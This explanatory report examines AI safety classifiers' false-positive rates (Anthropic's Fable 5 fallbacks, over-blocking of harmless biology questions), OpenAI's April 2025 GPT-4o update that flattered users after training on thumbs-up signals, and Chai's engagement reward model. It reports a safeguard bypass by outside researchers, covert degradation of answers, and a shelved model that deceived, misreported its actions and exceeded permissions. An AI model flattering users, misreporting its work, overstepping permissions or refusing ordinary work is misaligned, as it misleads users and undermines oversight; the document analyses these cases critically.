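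Anthropic's accompanying blog post, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, describes the 0.05% as a refusal rate on harmless queries and an 87% drop from the original system. The paper defines it as the share of queries refused, which includes any that were really about weapons. Real weapons requests are so rare that most of the flags were probably false alarms, as in the base-rate example earlier, but neither the post nor the paper reports a check of how many were.

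The 87% drop is from an older figure of 0.38% to a newer one of 0.05%. The older figure counted additional refusals per conversation under a constitution about chemical weapons, while the newer one counts refusals per query under a constitution that also covers biological, nuclear and radiological weapons. Cunningham and colleagues also report that a system of the older design refused 0.073% of production queries, a closer comparison that puts the drop at about 32%. Two intermediate designs refused fewer queries than the final one, at 0.038% and 0.036%.

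The new system's main advantages are that it needs 3.5% of the older design's computing power and is more robust. Paid testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older design.

### Fable 5 and the safety margin

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released one new model in two forms. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, with some safeguards lifted. Claude Fable 5 went to everyone, with new classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing one), and frontier AI development. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the new classifiers run alongside the older, narrower ones for chemical and biological weapons.

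Instead of refusing most flagged requests, Fable 5's system passes them to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, and informs the user. Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Users whose harmless requests are flagged still get an answer, though it may be worse.

Anthropic wrote in the launch announcement that it was no longer certain that blocking a narrow set of bioweapons questions was enough, because Fable 5 could do real scientific work and well-resourced groups might want its help. For now, the model would hand off most biology and chemistry requests.

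Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published three weeks later, explained the reasoning in terms of a safety margin. Requests range from clearly harmless through ambiguous to clearly harmful, and the classifiers have to block the ambiguous and harmful ones. Because the classifiers make mistakes, Anthropic sets the boundary further towards the harmless end. They then catch dangerous requests that look slightly milder than they are, but they also block many harmless ones. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

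Requests inside the margin are false positives that the developer has chosen to accept, unlike the Dungeons & Dragons flags of 2024, which were unintended. Outsiders who find that a classifier blocks harmless questions usually can't tell whether the developer intended it to.

### What "0.05%" and "less than 5%" refer to

Anthropic also said at launch that Fable 5's safeguards trigger, on average, in less than 5% of sessions. This figure is easy to confuse with the 0.05% from January because both describe how often Anthropic's classifiers interrupt people and appear to be percentages of the same thing.

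| System | Published figure | What Anthropic counted |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype for weapons requests | about 44% | Claude.ai traffic refused |
| Retrained with the same constitution | about 1.74% | Claude.ai traffic wrongly refused |
| Chemical-weapons version, February 2025 | 0.38 points | Extra refusals in 5,000 conversations |
| Two-stage system, January 2026 | 0.05% | Queries flagged in a month of Sonnet 4.5 traffic |
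| Fable 5 at launch, June 2026 | less than 5% | Sessions with at least one fallback |

The 0.05% covers weapons only, on an older model. The 5% covers all of Fable 5's fallbacks, including those for hacking and ordinary biology. The launch announcement attributes the 5% to "early data", presumably from customers with early access, since the model had only just gone on sale.

The unit matters as well. If each request has a probability q of being flagged, independently of the others, the share of sessions with at least one flag among n requests is

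1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

With q = 0.05% and n = 100, this is 4.9%. A classifier that flags one query in 2,000 could therefore interrupt about one long coding session in 20. Flags tend to cluster, because a person who asks one question about viruses often asks another, so the actual share of interrupted sessions would be lower. Counting by session also treats a single fallback the same as a fallback on every request.

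### A low average and a blocked profession

A figure of 5% for all sessions puts almost no limit on the rate for a small group. Any group that accounts for less than 5% of sessions could be sent to Opus every time without pushing the average above 5%. Suppose 3% of sessions involve biology and all of them fall back, as do 1% of the rest. The overall rate is 3% + 0.97%, or just under 4%, and a biologist who reads that the safeguards rarely trigger will find that they always do. (These shares are invented too.)

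The 2025 classifiers already showed this pattern. They added 0.38 percentage points to refusals on ordinary traffic, but when Sharma and colleagues tested them on 1,000 chemistry questions from WildChat users, they blocked 3.4% in addition to the 3.6% that Claude itself refused. They wrongly blocked 1.5% of chemistry questions from MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams at school and college level, and 26% of questions from GPQA, which are at graduate level. The researchers think that judging expert material takes more understanding of the subject than the classifiers had, and larger classifiers generally made fewer of these errors at the same level of protection against attacks.

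The low-compute first-stage probe in the 2026 design may have a similar bias. Cunningham and colleagues report that it flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the other classifiers did. The second stage may correct most of this, but they don't report the final false-positive rate for scientists.

The most detailed evidence on Fable 5 came from an anonymous tester outside Anthropic, who put 120 MMLU questions to the model through Claude Code and published the results as *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*. The classifiers blocked 43 of the questions (36%), while Opus 4.8 answered all 120.

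| Subject | Blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| High-school mathematics | 0 |
| Philosophy | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 |

One blocked question was about giraffes and natural selection. The test was small and nobody reviewed it, and the tester used the first 15 questions in each subject rather than a random selection. Still, 15 out of 15 is hard to put down to chance. If the true rate for such questions were below 82%, that result would happen less than 5% of the time. The overall 36% is much less informative because it depends on how many biology questions the tester chose to include.

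Virology questions got through more often than high-school biology questions, which suggests that the classifier was reacting to the topic rather than the danger. This fits Anthropic's later confirmation, in August, that it had deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. The giraffe question was therefore probably within the range Anthropic meant to block.

The blocked questions in this test also produced an error instead of an answer from Opus 4.8. The tester warned that one such error could halt an entire task shared between several AI agents. The fallback may therefore have been more disruptive for programmers running automated jobs than for people chatting on the website.

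Measured rates can also fall because affected users leave. If biologists try Fable 5 and stop using it because it always hands them over to Opus, their sessions disappear from the data and the average improves.

### The hidden safeguards

The biggest outcry at launch was over the smallest category, requests about frontier AI development, such as building the infrastructure to train large models. Fable 5 would answer these requests less well without the user knowing, rather than fall back visibly. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that Anthropic disclosed this in the 319-page system card and estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic. The methods included modifying the user's prompt and steering the model's internal activations, according to the original card, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

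Researchers and developers objected that a tool should either do what they ask or tell them that it won't. Anthropic reversed the policy within two days. A spokesperson told Fortune that the company had made "the wrong tradeoff" and apologized. Flagged requests of this kind would now go visibly to Opus 4.8, and Willison recorded that software using the API would receive a reason. He welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of refusals. The company revised the system card on 11 June.

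Hidden safeguards also make a classifier's mistakes harder to find. Users who see a notice can complain, but someone who gets an answer weakened without notice will think the model is bad at the task. Anthropic would have had to find these false positives by itself, and its estimate of 0.03% would have been nearly impossible for anyone else to check.

With the same launch, Anthropic also began keeping all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, including business customers' traffic, partly to identify and reduce false positives. It promised not to train new Claude models on the data.

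### The June classifier that blocked more

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government placed export controls on both models, which barred foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify some software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability.

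Anthropic tested other models and found that several less capable ones, including Opus 4.8, could identify the same vulnerabilities. It concluded that the researchers had elicited a borderline behaviour that the safeguards blocked only as a precaution, not a capability unique to Fable 5. It still trained a new classifier, and on 30 June it announced that this classifier stopped the reported technique in over 99% of cases and that the government had lifted the controls. Fable 5 returned the next day.

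Anthropic also told users in the announcement that the new classifier would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. It published a measurement of how well the change worked against one technique, but the announcement included no figure for the increase in harmless requests flagged.

Anthropic made this revision in response to a single report of under-refusal, backed by a government order, rather than a count of conversations. The classifier changed in less than three weeks, while the complaints about biology from launch week were not addressed until August. Part of the difference is technical, because blocking one known behaviour is easier than teaching a classifier which parts of biology are harmless. But a company also has much more to lose from one bad answer than from a thousand unnecessary fallbacks, and it probably sets its priorities accordingly.

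The episode also revealed a drawback of wide margins, which is that they give outsiders more failures to report. A model looks broken when it does something its safeguards should have blocked, even if the thing is harmless. Anthropic argues that wide margins make jailbreaks less dangerous, because someone who gets slightly past the boundary usually finds only harmless material, and says that is what happened here.

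### The August biology constitution

On 7 August, Anthropic announced a new biology classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes the steps, which follow the 2025 method. Staff rewrote the constitution over several weeks and described harmless uses in detail. Experts inside and outside the company commented on the changes. Anthropic then generated new training data from the rewritten constitution, retrained the classifier and checked that it still generally triggered on harmful requests and on research that could serve either medicine or weapons.

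In Anthropic's own testing, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products. Users would see far fewer when asking about symptoms, lab results or biology coursework, and doctors would get more help with clinical tasks. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design would still fall back, now to Opus 5, a newer model than Opus 4.8. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

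The 85% figure is also an average, so it can hide a different result for one group. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 biology fallbacks before the change, 900 might come from students and patients and 100 from virologists.

| Group | Fallbacks before | Fallbacks after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students and patients | 900 | 50 | −94% |
| Virologists | 100 | 100 | none |
| All | 1,000 | 150 | −85% |

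With these invented numbers, the virologists' share of all fallbacks rises from a tenth to two-thirds, though nothing has improved for them. A developer that wants to reduce the total will naturally start with the common, easy questions. That helps the most people, but the total also falls fastest when the developer leaves the hardest cases alone.

In August, Anthropic described the 85% as a reduction in biology-related fallbacks in general. *Made with Fable 5.1*, its September announcement of the next version, describes it as a reduction in how often the classifiers fire on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. The two figures would match only if nearly all the fallbacks came from elementary questions. If the September wording is the accurate one, the reduction across all biology requests could be smaller.

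Neither announcement gives a miss rate. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier would still generally trigger on dangerous content, but readers can't tell whether it catches as much as the old one did. A higher miss rate would be unsurprising, because the old classifier caught dangerous biology by flagging nearly all biology. Anthropic may be withholding the number for security reasons, but without it the public evidence covers only false positives.

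### Cybersecurity changes in September

Anthropic reported that Claude Code users could expect around 60% fewer interventions per session from Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards than from the previous safeguards on Fable 5. The June classifier had made Fable 5 flag more harmless coding, so the reduction from the level at launch would be smaller. If the classifier had raised interventions from 100 to 150, for example, a 60% cut would bring them down to 60, which is 40% below the level at launch. Anthropic says in the Fable 5.1 system card that the new safeguards produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch, but it doesn't say how many fewer.

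Some of the reduction came from a rule change. Fable 5.1 may look for software vulnerabilities, which Fable 5 was not supposed to do, but it may not write code to exploit them. Anthropic's announcement also describes the reduction as 60% fewer false positives. However, interventions against looking for vulnerabilities were correct under the old rule. They disappear when the rule changes, even if the classifier is no better at telling requests apart. Anthropic would have to apply the new rule to the old classifier's decisions to separate the effect of the rule change from any improvement in the classifier.

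Several tasks still go to an Opus model, including penetration testing, in which a security specialist attacks a system with the owner's permission. Fable 5.1 also keeps a wide safety margin because it has greater cyber abilities than Opus 5, and its safeguards are still more likely to trigger. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Opus 5 uses a similar two-stage check and that cyber requests trigger a fallback less often than they did with Fable 5.

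For professionals, Anthropic now relies on checking the person instead of the request. To make a live vaccine, scientists must grow the pathogen it protects against, and a request for help with this may read the same whether it comes from a vaccine laboratory or someone building a weapon. Even a very detailed constitution cannot distinguish between identical requests. Anthropic has therefore set up programmes that give vetted biologists and security specialists access to Mythos 5.1 with looser safeguards. As of September, the biology programme had enrolled its first participants, and Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organizations.

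### Starting broad and narrowing later

Anthropic argues that most users gained from its decision to launch with crude safeguards, because waiting for precise classifiers would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Mowshowitz likewise argues, from the user's side, that nobody was going to offer Mythos to the public without safeguards, so users who were sent to Opus 5% of the time would otherwise have had only Opus.

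The dates support this. The biology classifier for ordinary users was ready on 7 August, 59 days after the launch. Holding Fable 5 back until then would have made people who write software or analyse contracts wait two months because of biology questions they don't ask. If the model could help someone build a biological weapon, as the company's tests suggested, releasing it with a narrow, untested filter would have been reckless.

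The argument is weaker for people far from the average. A virologist gets Opus either way, so they gain almost nothing from the early launch. They are no worse off than before, at least until colleagues in other fields begin to work faster. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's effort to build an AI scientist, made a similar complaint about the limits on AI development, arguing that they would hold back people who apply AI to cancer and Alzheimer's disease, Goldman reported.

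Programmers had a different complaint. They had already started using Fable 5 in their work when the June classifier made it interrupt them more often, so for some of them it became worse than it had been. The improvement did not come until September.

Some groups have also waited much longer than others. Patients and students waited two months for access, but professional biologists still had no general access in September. A company has less commercial reason to hurry once most of its customers are satisfied, although drug companies are rich enough to be an exception. Anthropic would be easier to hold to its promise if it published fallback rates for a few professions as well as for all sessions. It has enough traffic to calculate these rates, and publishing them would reveal little about how to get past the classifier.

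Fallbacks also cause problems for independent testers, because they change which model is being tested. In the benchmark results Anthropic published with Fable 5.1, Opus models completed some of the tasks on which the safeguards had intervened, while on a test of computer use such tasks scored zero. Anthropic notes that this probably lowers the scores of both Fable models. An outside researcher who tests Fable 5 on biology and ignores the fallback notices will be grading Opus for much of the test. Repeating the test after a recalibration may show a large improvement even though the model hasn't changed.

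## The GPT-4o update that flattered users, April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users. OpenAI had used clicks from users as a reward in training, and users who tried the new version in an A/B test before release had liked it. The same kind of approval therefore helped to shape the model and to get it released. The case is unusually well documented because OpenAI published two accounts of it and many of its employees later spoke to reporters.

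### From release to rollback

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. It expected the change to be fairly subtle and didn't announce it in advance. By the weekend, people were posting examples of sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear instead of what is accurate or useful.

Willison (2025) cited a Reddit case in which a user proposed a business selling literal "shit on a stick". ChatGPT called the idea "genius" and praised the user's plans for production, safety and marketing. In an example from X, another user asked ChatGPT whether they were one of the smartest, kindest and most morally correct people ever to live. ChatGPT answered that they "might actually be closer to that than you realize", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*.

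These users were probably baiting the model, but it behaved much the same with people who wanted real advice. When a reporter for Fortune (2025) asked for feedback on an outline, ChatGPT called the material "absolutely pivotal" and "a game-changer". The reporter enjoyed the praise, but then wondered whether ChatGPT would ever call an idea second-rate. One person can't easily tell, because each user sees only the praise for their own work. The problem became obvious when people compared examples in public and saw that terrible ideas got the same praise as good ones.

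OpenAI described more serious effects as well. The model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

OpenAI watched early reactions for two days and concluded on Sunday 27 April that the model wasn't behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. On Tuesday afternoon its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the update was "100% rolled back for free users" and that paying users would follow, Fortune reported. OpenAI published a short explanation the same day and a much longer one on 2 May. Neither includes a count of sycophantic answers before or during the update, so the size of the change is unknown.

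### The system prompt was not the cause

Aidan McLaughlin of OpenAI gave the first public diagnosis, which was wrong. He wrote on X that the company had launched with a system message that "had unintended behavior effects" and had found a fix. Willison then published a comparison of the old and new prompts, which an outsider had extracted from ChatGPT. In the old prompt, OpenAI instructed the model to adapt to the user's tone and try to match their "vibe". In the new one, it instructed the model to be warm but honest and to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery".

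OpenAI later confirmed that the "vibe" instruction hadn't caused the problem, though it had looked like a complete explanation. Other observers reported that the instruction had been in the prompt for much longer, as Willison noted in a correction. The new wording was a temporary measure while the company restored the old model.

A new instruction can suppress a behaviour that the old instructions didn't cause, so an improvement after a prompt change is weak evidence of where the behaviour came from. If OpenAI had changed only the system prompt, it would have kept a model that was still inclined to flatter and relied on a few sentences to restrain it. System prompts are easy to modify but affect a model's answers less than post-training does, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025).

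### How several good changes made a bad one

OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT develop over time. A user who gets praise for a weak business plan may click thumbs-up within seconds and lose their savings six months later, and the developer has no record connecting the two.

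OpenAI gave a fuller explanation on 2 May. The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, better use of memory (information from a user's earlier conversations) and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial on its own. One added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company acknowledges, and experiments have confirmed, that user feedback sometimes favours more agreeable answers.

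An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the total reward for an answer is a weighted sum of a primary signal, which covers things like accuracy, and a thumbs signal, which predicts whether users will click thumbs-up. A user asks about a mediocre business plan. A frank answer scores 0.70 on the primary signal and 0.50 on thumbs, while a flattering one scores 0.60 and 0.80. If the primary signal has a weight of 0.9 and the thumbs signal 0.1, the totals are

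frank: 0.9 × 0.70 + 0.1 × 0.50 = 0.68

flattering: 0.9 × 0.60 + 0.1 × 0.80 = 0.62

and training favours the frank answer. The result changes as weight moves to the thumbs signal.

| Weight on primary signal | Weight on thumbs | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.64 | 0.66 |

The flattering answer scores 0.10 lower on the primary signal and 0.30 higher on thumbs, so it wins once thumbs has more than a quarter of the total weight. Suppose engineers test two separate changes, each of which moves 0.1 of the weight from the primary signal to thumbs. Either change alone leaves the frank answer ahead, so both pass, but together they put the flattering answer ahead by 0.02. Training repeats this comparison over many answers and pushes the model in the same direction each time, so even this small lead can eventually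 change its behaviour a lot.

OpenAI hasn't published its real weights, and the example leaves out memory and fresher data, which aren't reward signals and must have had their effect in some other way. The company said memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but it had no evidence of a broad effect. It also called its explanation an early assessment. Retraining the model several times, leaving out one change each time, would test the explanation directly, but OpenAI's account doesn't describe such an experiment.

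The thumbs signal also can't explain why GPT-4o was sycophantic before April. Altman wrote on X that the last couple of updates had made the model "too sycophant-y and annoying", according to Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025).

A Wall Street Journal article, *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), suggests an older cause. It describes an internal shift towards training on user feedback instead of professionals' ratings. According to extracts in ziyunli's post of the same title, ChatGPT showed users pairs of answers millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained GPT-4o on their choices. Some staff had warned that relying too heavily on such signals could make the model unsafe. If this is right, users' approval was already influencing GPT-4o before the April update strengthened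 that influence.

### Why the checks let it through

OpenAI ran all its usual checks before the release, but none of them measured sycophancy. The company had already written in its Model Spec that the assistant "exists to help the user, not flatter them".

The offline evaluations covered maths, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness, and the results generally looked good. OpenAI later concluded that these tests weren't broad or deep enough to catch sycophancy. A model can improve at maths while flattering people more, and a maths test won't detect the flattery.

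OpenAI's safety evaluations, which can block a release, mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users, such as someone seeking help with a crime. They also covered high-stakes questions about topics such as suicide and health. Neither category includes excessive praise for an ordinary user's business plan. OpenAI had some tests for other misbehaviour, such as deception, but used them mainly to track progress. Its research on related problems, including emotional reliance on ChatGPT, wasn't yet part of the release process.

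The A/B test did measure something relevant to sycophancy, but a more sycophantic model would tend to score higher on it. The test counted thumbs-up clicks, which OpenAI had just trained the model to earn, so a good score partly confirmed that the training had worked. It couldn't show whether users clicked because the answers were better or more flattering.

Suppose that 80% of updates that make a model more useful do well in such a test, and so do 80% of updates that only make it more flattering (these numbers are also invented). A good result would then give the developer no evidence about which kind of update it was testing. Adding more users to the test would only make the developer more certain that users liked the update.

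In the last check before launch, which OpenAI informally calls a "vibe check", experienced staff chatted with the new model, and some reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some testers were more concerned about changes in tone and style. The company weighed these impressions against the positive test results and decided to launch, a decision it has since called "the wrong call".

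Some of this is clearer in hindsight. "Slightly off" is a vague complaint, tone is partly a matter of taste, and experienced testers probably dislike something about every new version. If a company held back a release after every such remark, it would rarely release anything.

The A/B results gave OpenAI little reason to dismiss the testers' complaint. If the model had become too eager to please, testers would find it off-putting and users would click thumbs-up, and both happened. The two findings were compatible, but OpenAI treated them as if one had to outweigh the other.

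OpenAI could also have tested the complaint by giving the old and new versions the same 200 mediocre business plans and counting how many each version praised. This would probably have taken only days. Anthropic had built a sycophancy test in 2022, and OpenAI has since developed a way to replay real conversations using an unreleased model.

### What employees told The New York Times

*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), published in The New York Times in November 2025, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some speaking with the company's approval and others anonymously. It reports that engineers created many candidate versions for the April update and A/B tested the handful with the best intelligence and safety scores. Users preferred the answers of a version known internally as HH and, according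 to four employees, were more likely to come back to it daily.

In its account, OpenAI lists "usage patterns" among the things it measures in A/B tests, but does not say that return visits helped this version win. According to the Times, by April 2025 the share of people who returned daily or weekly had become an important measure for the product team under Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT.

The Times also reports a stronger version of the testers' warning. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said the team had found HH too eager to keep the conversation going and to validate users with over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy problem.

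This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing. Both accounts could be narrowly true if the team discussed the problem on Slack but never recorded it as a formal test result. OpenAI acknowledges that staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time. Still, "slightly off" sounds vaguer than the warning these employees describe, and overruling a specific warning would have been harder to justify.

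An earlier sign came in March, when Altman and other leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. But OpenAI's investigators were searching conversations for problems such as fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation. They weren't yet looking for psychological distress, so a rise in it would not have appeared in any aggregate finding.

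GPT-4o was still sycophantic after the rollback. OpenAI restored a version from late March, known internally as GG, and publicly described its behaviour as "more balanced". Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was one of the versions Altman had criticized as sycophantic. The company kept it because going back further would have lost gains in maths, science and coding.

The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who were hospitalized and three who died. HH, the April update, was available for only a few days, so it can't explain most of these cases. The cases are too few and too selectively gathered to show how often ChatGPT causes a crisis, but they suggest that the sycophancy that remained after the rollback deserved more attention than it got.

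OpenAI spokesperson Hannah Wong defended the company's use of return visits, telling the Times that it wants to help users "thrive and reach their goals" and that people returning "shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to". People often do return to a product because it is useful, but they may also return because a chatbot agrees with everything they say, and the figure for return visits doesn't show which reason applies.

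OpenAI and researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month, and the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have harmed them, or people who were already struggling may have used it more. Either way, a product team can't assume that more use means users are better off.

### "Code Orange" and the return of user signals

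In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the default model. GPT-5 was less validating, and some users complained that it was colder. In October, Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all staff. According to four employees with access to the company's Slack, he wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

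The "code red" label may not mean much, because OpenAI has used it several times to focus staff on a single goal, its research chief Mark Chen said in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025). The goal of increasing daily users matters more, because it can influence which version of a model the team chooses. If two versions do equally well on tests of quality but people return to one more often, a team that must increase daily users has a reason to pick that one, even if people return because it flatters them.

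In December, Altman declared a code red of his own and asked staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". Schechner and colleagues write that he believed OpenAI had dealt with the worst effects of training on user feedback and could now benefit from it. Someone who worked on GPT-4o told them that these signals had produced a "wow" increase in daily users.

Returning to user signals may be reasonable. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, as OpenAI points out, and a company that ignored its users would miss many real failures. In the worked example, giving thumbs ratings a weight of 0.1 does no harm. But the signals are safe to use only if some other measurement would reveal rising sycophancy, and OpenAI had no such measurement in April.

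### What OpenAI promised

In its two accounts, OpenAI committed itself to a long list of changes, of which these were the main ones:

- add sycophancy tests to the release process, and improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests generally
- treat behaviour problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as grounds to block a launch, even when the A/B results look good
- give more weight to spot checks by staff
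- let volunteers try some models in an "alpha" phase before release
- announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations
- give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction
- give users more control over ChatGPT's personality

There is good evidence for the sycophancy tests. In training GPT-5, OpenAI scored the model's answers for sycophancy on conversations resembling production traffic and used the scores as a reward signal. On a fixed set of prompts, the average score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model, a drop of 64%. According to OpenAI, sycophantic answers became 69% less common for free users and 75% for paying users in early A/B tests on real traffic.

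The offline and live results are reassuringly close, but the system card doesn't specify whether the same grader produced both the training reward and these results. If it did, the model may partly have learned to avoid the kinds of flattery that this grader detects, much as the April model learned to earn thumbs-up clicks. Tests by outsiders are therefore useful. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* cites a study by researchers at City University of New York and King's College London, in which GPT-5.2 performed substantially better on safety than GPT-4o. It also cites research by the non-profit laboratory Transluce, which found that the later GPT-5.6 Sol was less likely to reinforce potentially delusional beliefs.

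OpenAI also seems to test small updates for sycophancy. After users complained that GPT-5 was too formal, the company announced that it was making the model warmer, with touches like "Good question", and that internal tests showed "no rise in sycophancy". A user quoted the announcement in *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum. OpenAI had failed to announce this kind of subtle change in April. The announcement as quoted only partly fulfils the promise, because it gives no test results and mentions no known limitations. For an October 2025 update, OpenAI published safety results for the old and new versions, including results on a new test of emotional reliance.

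By early 2026, users could also choose a base style such as "Friendly" and adjust ChatGPT's warmth and enthusiasm. This lets people who dislike praise avoid it, but those most at risk from a flattering chatbot may well turn the warmth up.

The clearest public test of the promise to block launches over behaviour came in September 2026, when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes failed to report its actions accurately, and tended to go beyond what it had permission to do. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that it "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had improved in other ways, such as giving up less often on hard tasks, but NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1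 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that these gains weren't enough.

Deception was on the 2025 list, so this decision is consistent with OpenAI's promise. But it was easier in one respect, because OpenAI's tests had detected the problem. In April 2025 the tests looked good and only the staff's impressions were bad. OpenAI promised to block a launch in that situation too, but we can't tell from the Astra case whether it would. Heavy scrutiny over incidents involving its AI agents may also have made the company more cautious by September 2026.

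Much less public evidence exists on OpenAI's promises about the alpha phase, the weight given to spot checks and the use of long-term satisfaction. OpenAI could have kept all three without outsiders being able to tell. The promise about long-term satisfaction is also the hardest to keep, because the company would have to find out months later whether an answer had helped.

### Retiring GPT-4o

OpenAI first removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. Paying customers protested so strongly that the company reversed the decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*.

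In September, OpenAI began testing a system that could pass individual messages on sensitive or emotional topics to GPT-5 or a reasoning model, which takes longer to work through a problem before answering. Some GPT-4o users objected. Turley said in a post quoted by Willison that each switch was temporary and that users could ask ChatGPT which model was active. Anthropic's fallback for Fable 5 also switched models, but it used a less capable model, while OpenAI used one it considered safer.

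On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. It explained that newer models now offered the warmth and creative help that people had valued in GPT-4o, and that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. The Wall Street Journal reported a further reason, according to The Decoder's summary. OpenAI officials had said in internal meetings that they found the model's potential for harm difficult to contain and would prefer to move users to safer models. A California judge had recently consolidated 13 lawsuits against OpenAI involving suicides, suicide attempts, mental breakdowns and at least one killing. No court has yet ruled on the allegations in these suits.

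The 0.1% probably understates how many people wanted to keep GPT-4o. OpenAI had restored it only for paying subscribers, so most ChatGPT users couldn't choose it, and those who could had to select it in place of the default. Even so, with 800 million people using ChatGPT each week, 0.1% could be several hundred thousand people.

Some users were deeply attached to GPT-4o. More than 20,000 people signed petitions against its retirement, one of which called for Altman to retire instead. Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona, told the Journal that GPT-4o had talked him out of a suicide attempt and that getting rid of it was "evil". The Human Line Project, a support group for people harmed by chatbots, had collected about 300 cases of chatbot-related delusions, most of them involving GPT-4o.

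The petitions and case reports don't show whether GPT-4o did more good than harm. A count of thumbs-up clicks wouldn't either, because a user it helped through a crisis and a user whose delusion it encouraged might both have rated it highly. OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT as planned but kept it available through the API.

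## Experiments in training chatbots on user reactions

OpenAI hasn't published a test of how much thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed to GPT-4o's sycophancy, but other researchers have studied such signals more directly. Their experiments cover companion chatbots, simulated therapy sessions, advice about personal conflicts and code completion. The results depend heavily on whether users can judge an answer when they react to it.

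### Chai's reward for engagement

Chai is an app where people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company behind the app trained a reward model on its users' behaviour. The researchers assume that people who enjoy a chatbot's answers will talk for longer and come back more often.

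Paying people to rank answers is slow and expensive, so Chai labelled answers using user actions the app already recorded. In one method, it labelled an answer as engaging if the user went on to send more messages. In another, it did so if the user didn't press the button that requests a different answer. Chai then trained a small language model on millions of labelled answers to predict whether a new one would count as engaging.

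For each reply, Chai's chatbot generated four candidates, the reward model scored them, and the app showed the user the one with the highest score. This is a mild form of optimization, because Chai didn't retrain the chatbot itself and users only saw replies it might have given anyway.

The company compared three versions of the reward model with no reward model, giving each to a separate group of new users for 30 days.

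| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for another answer | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

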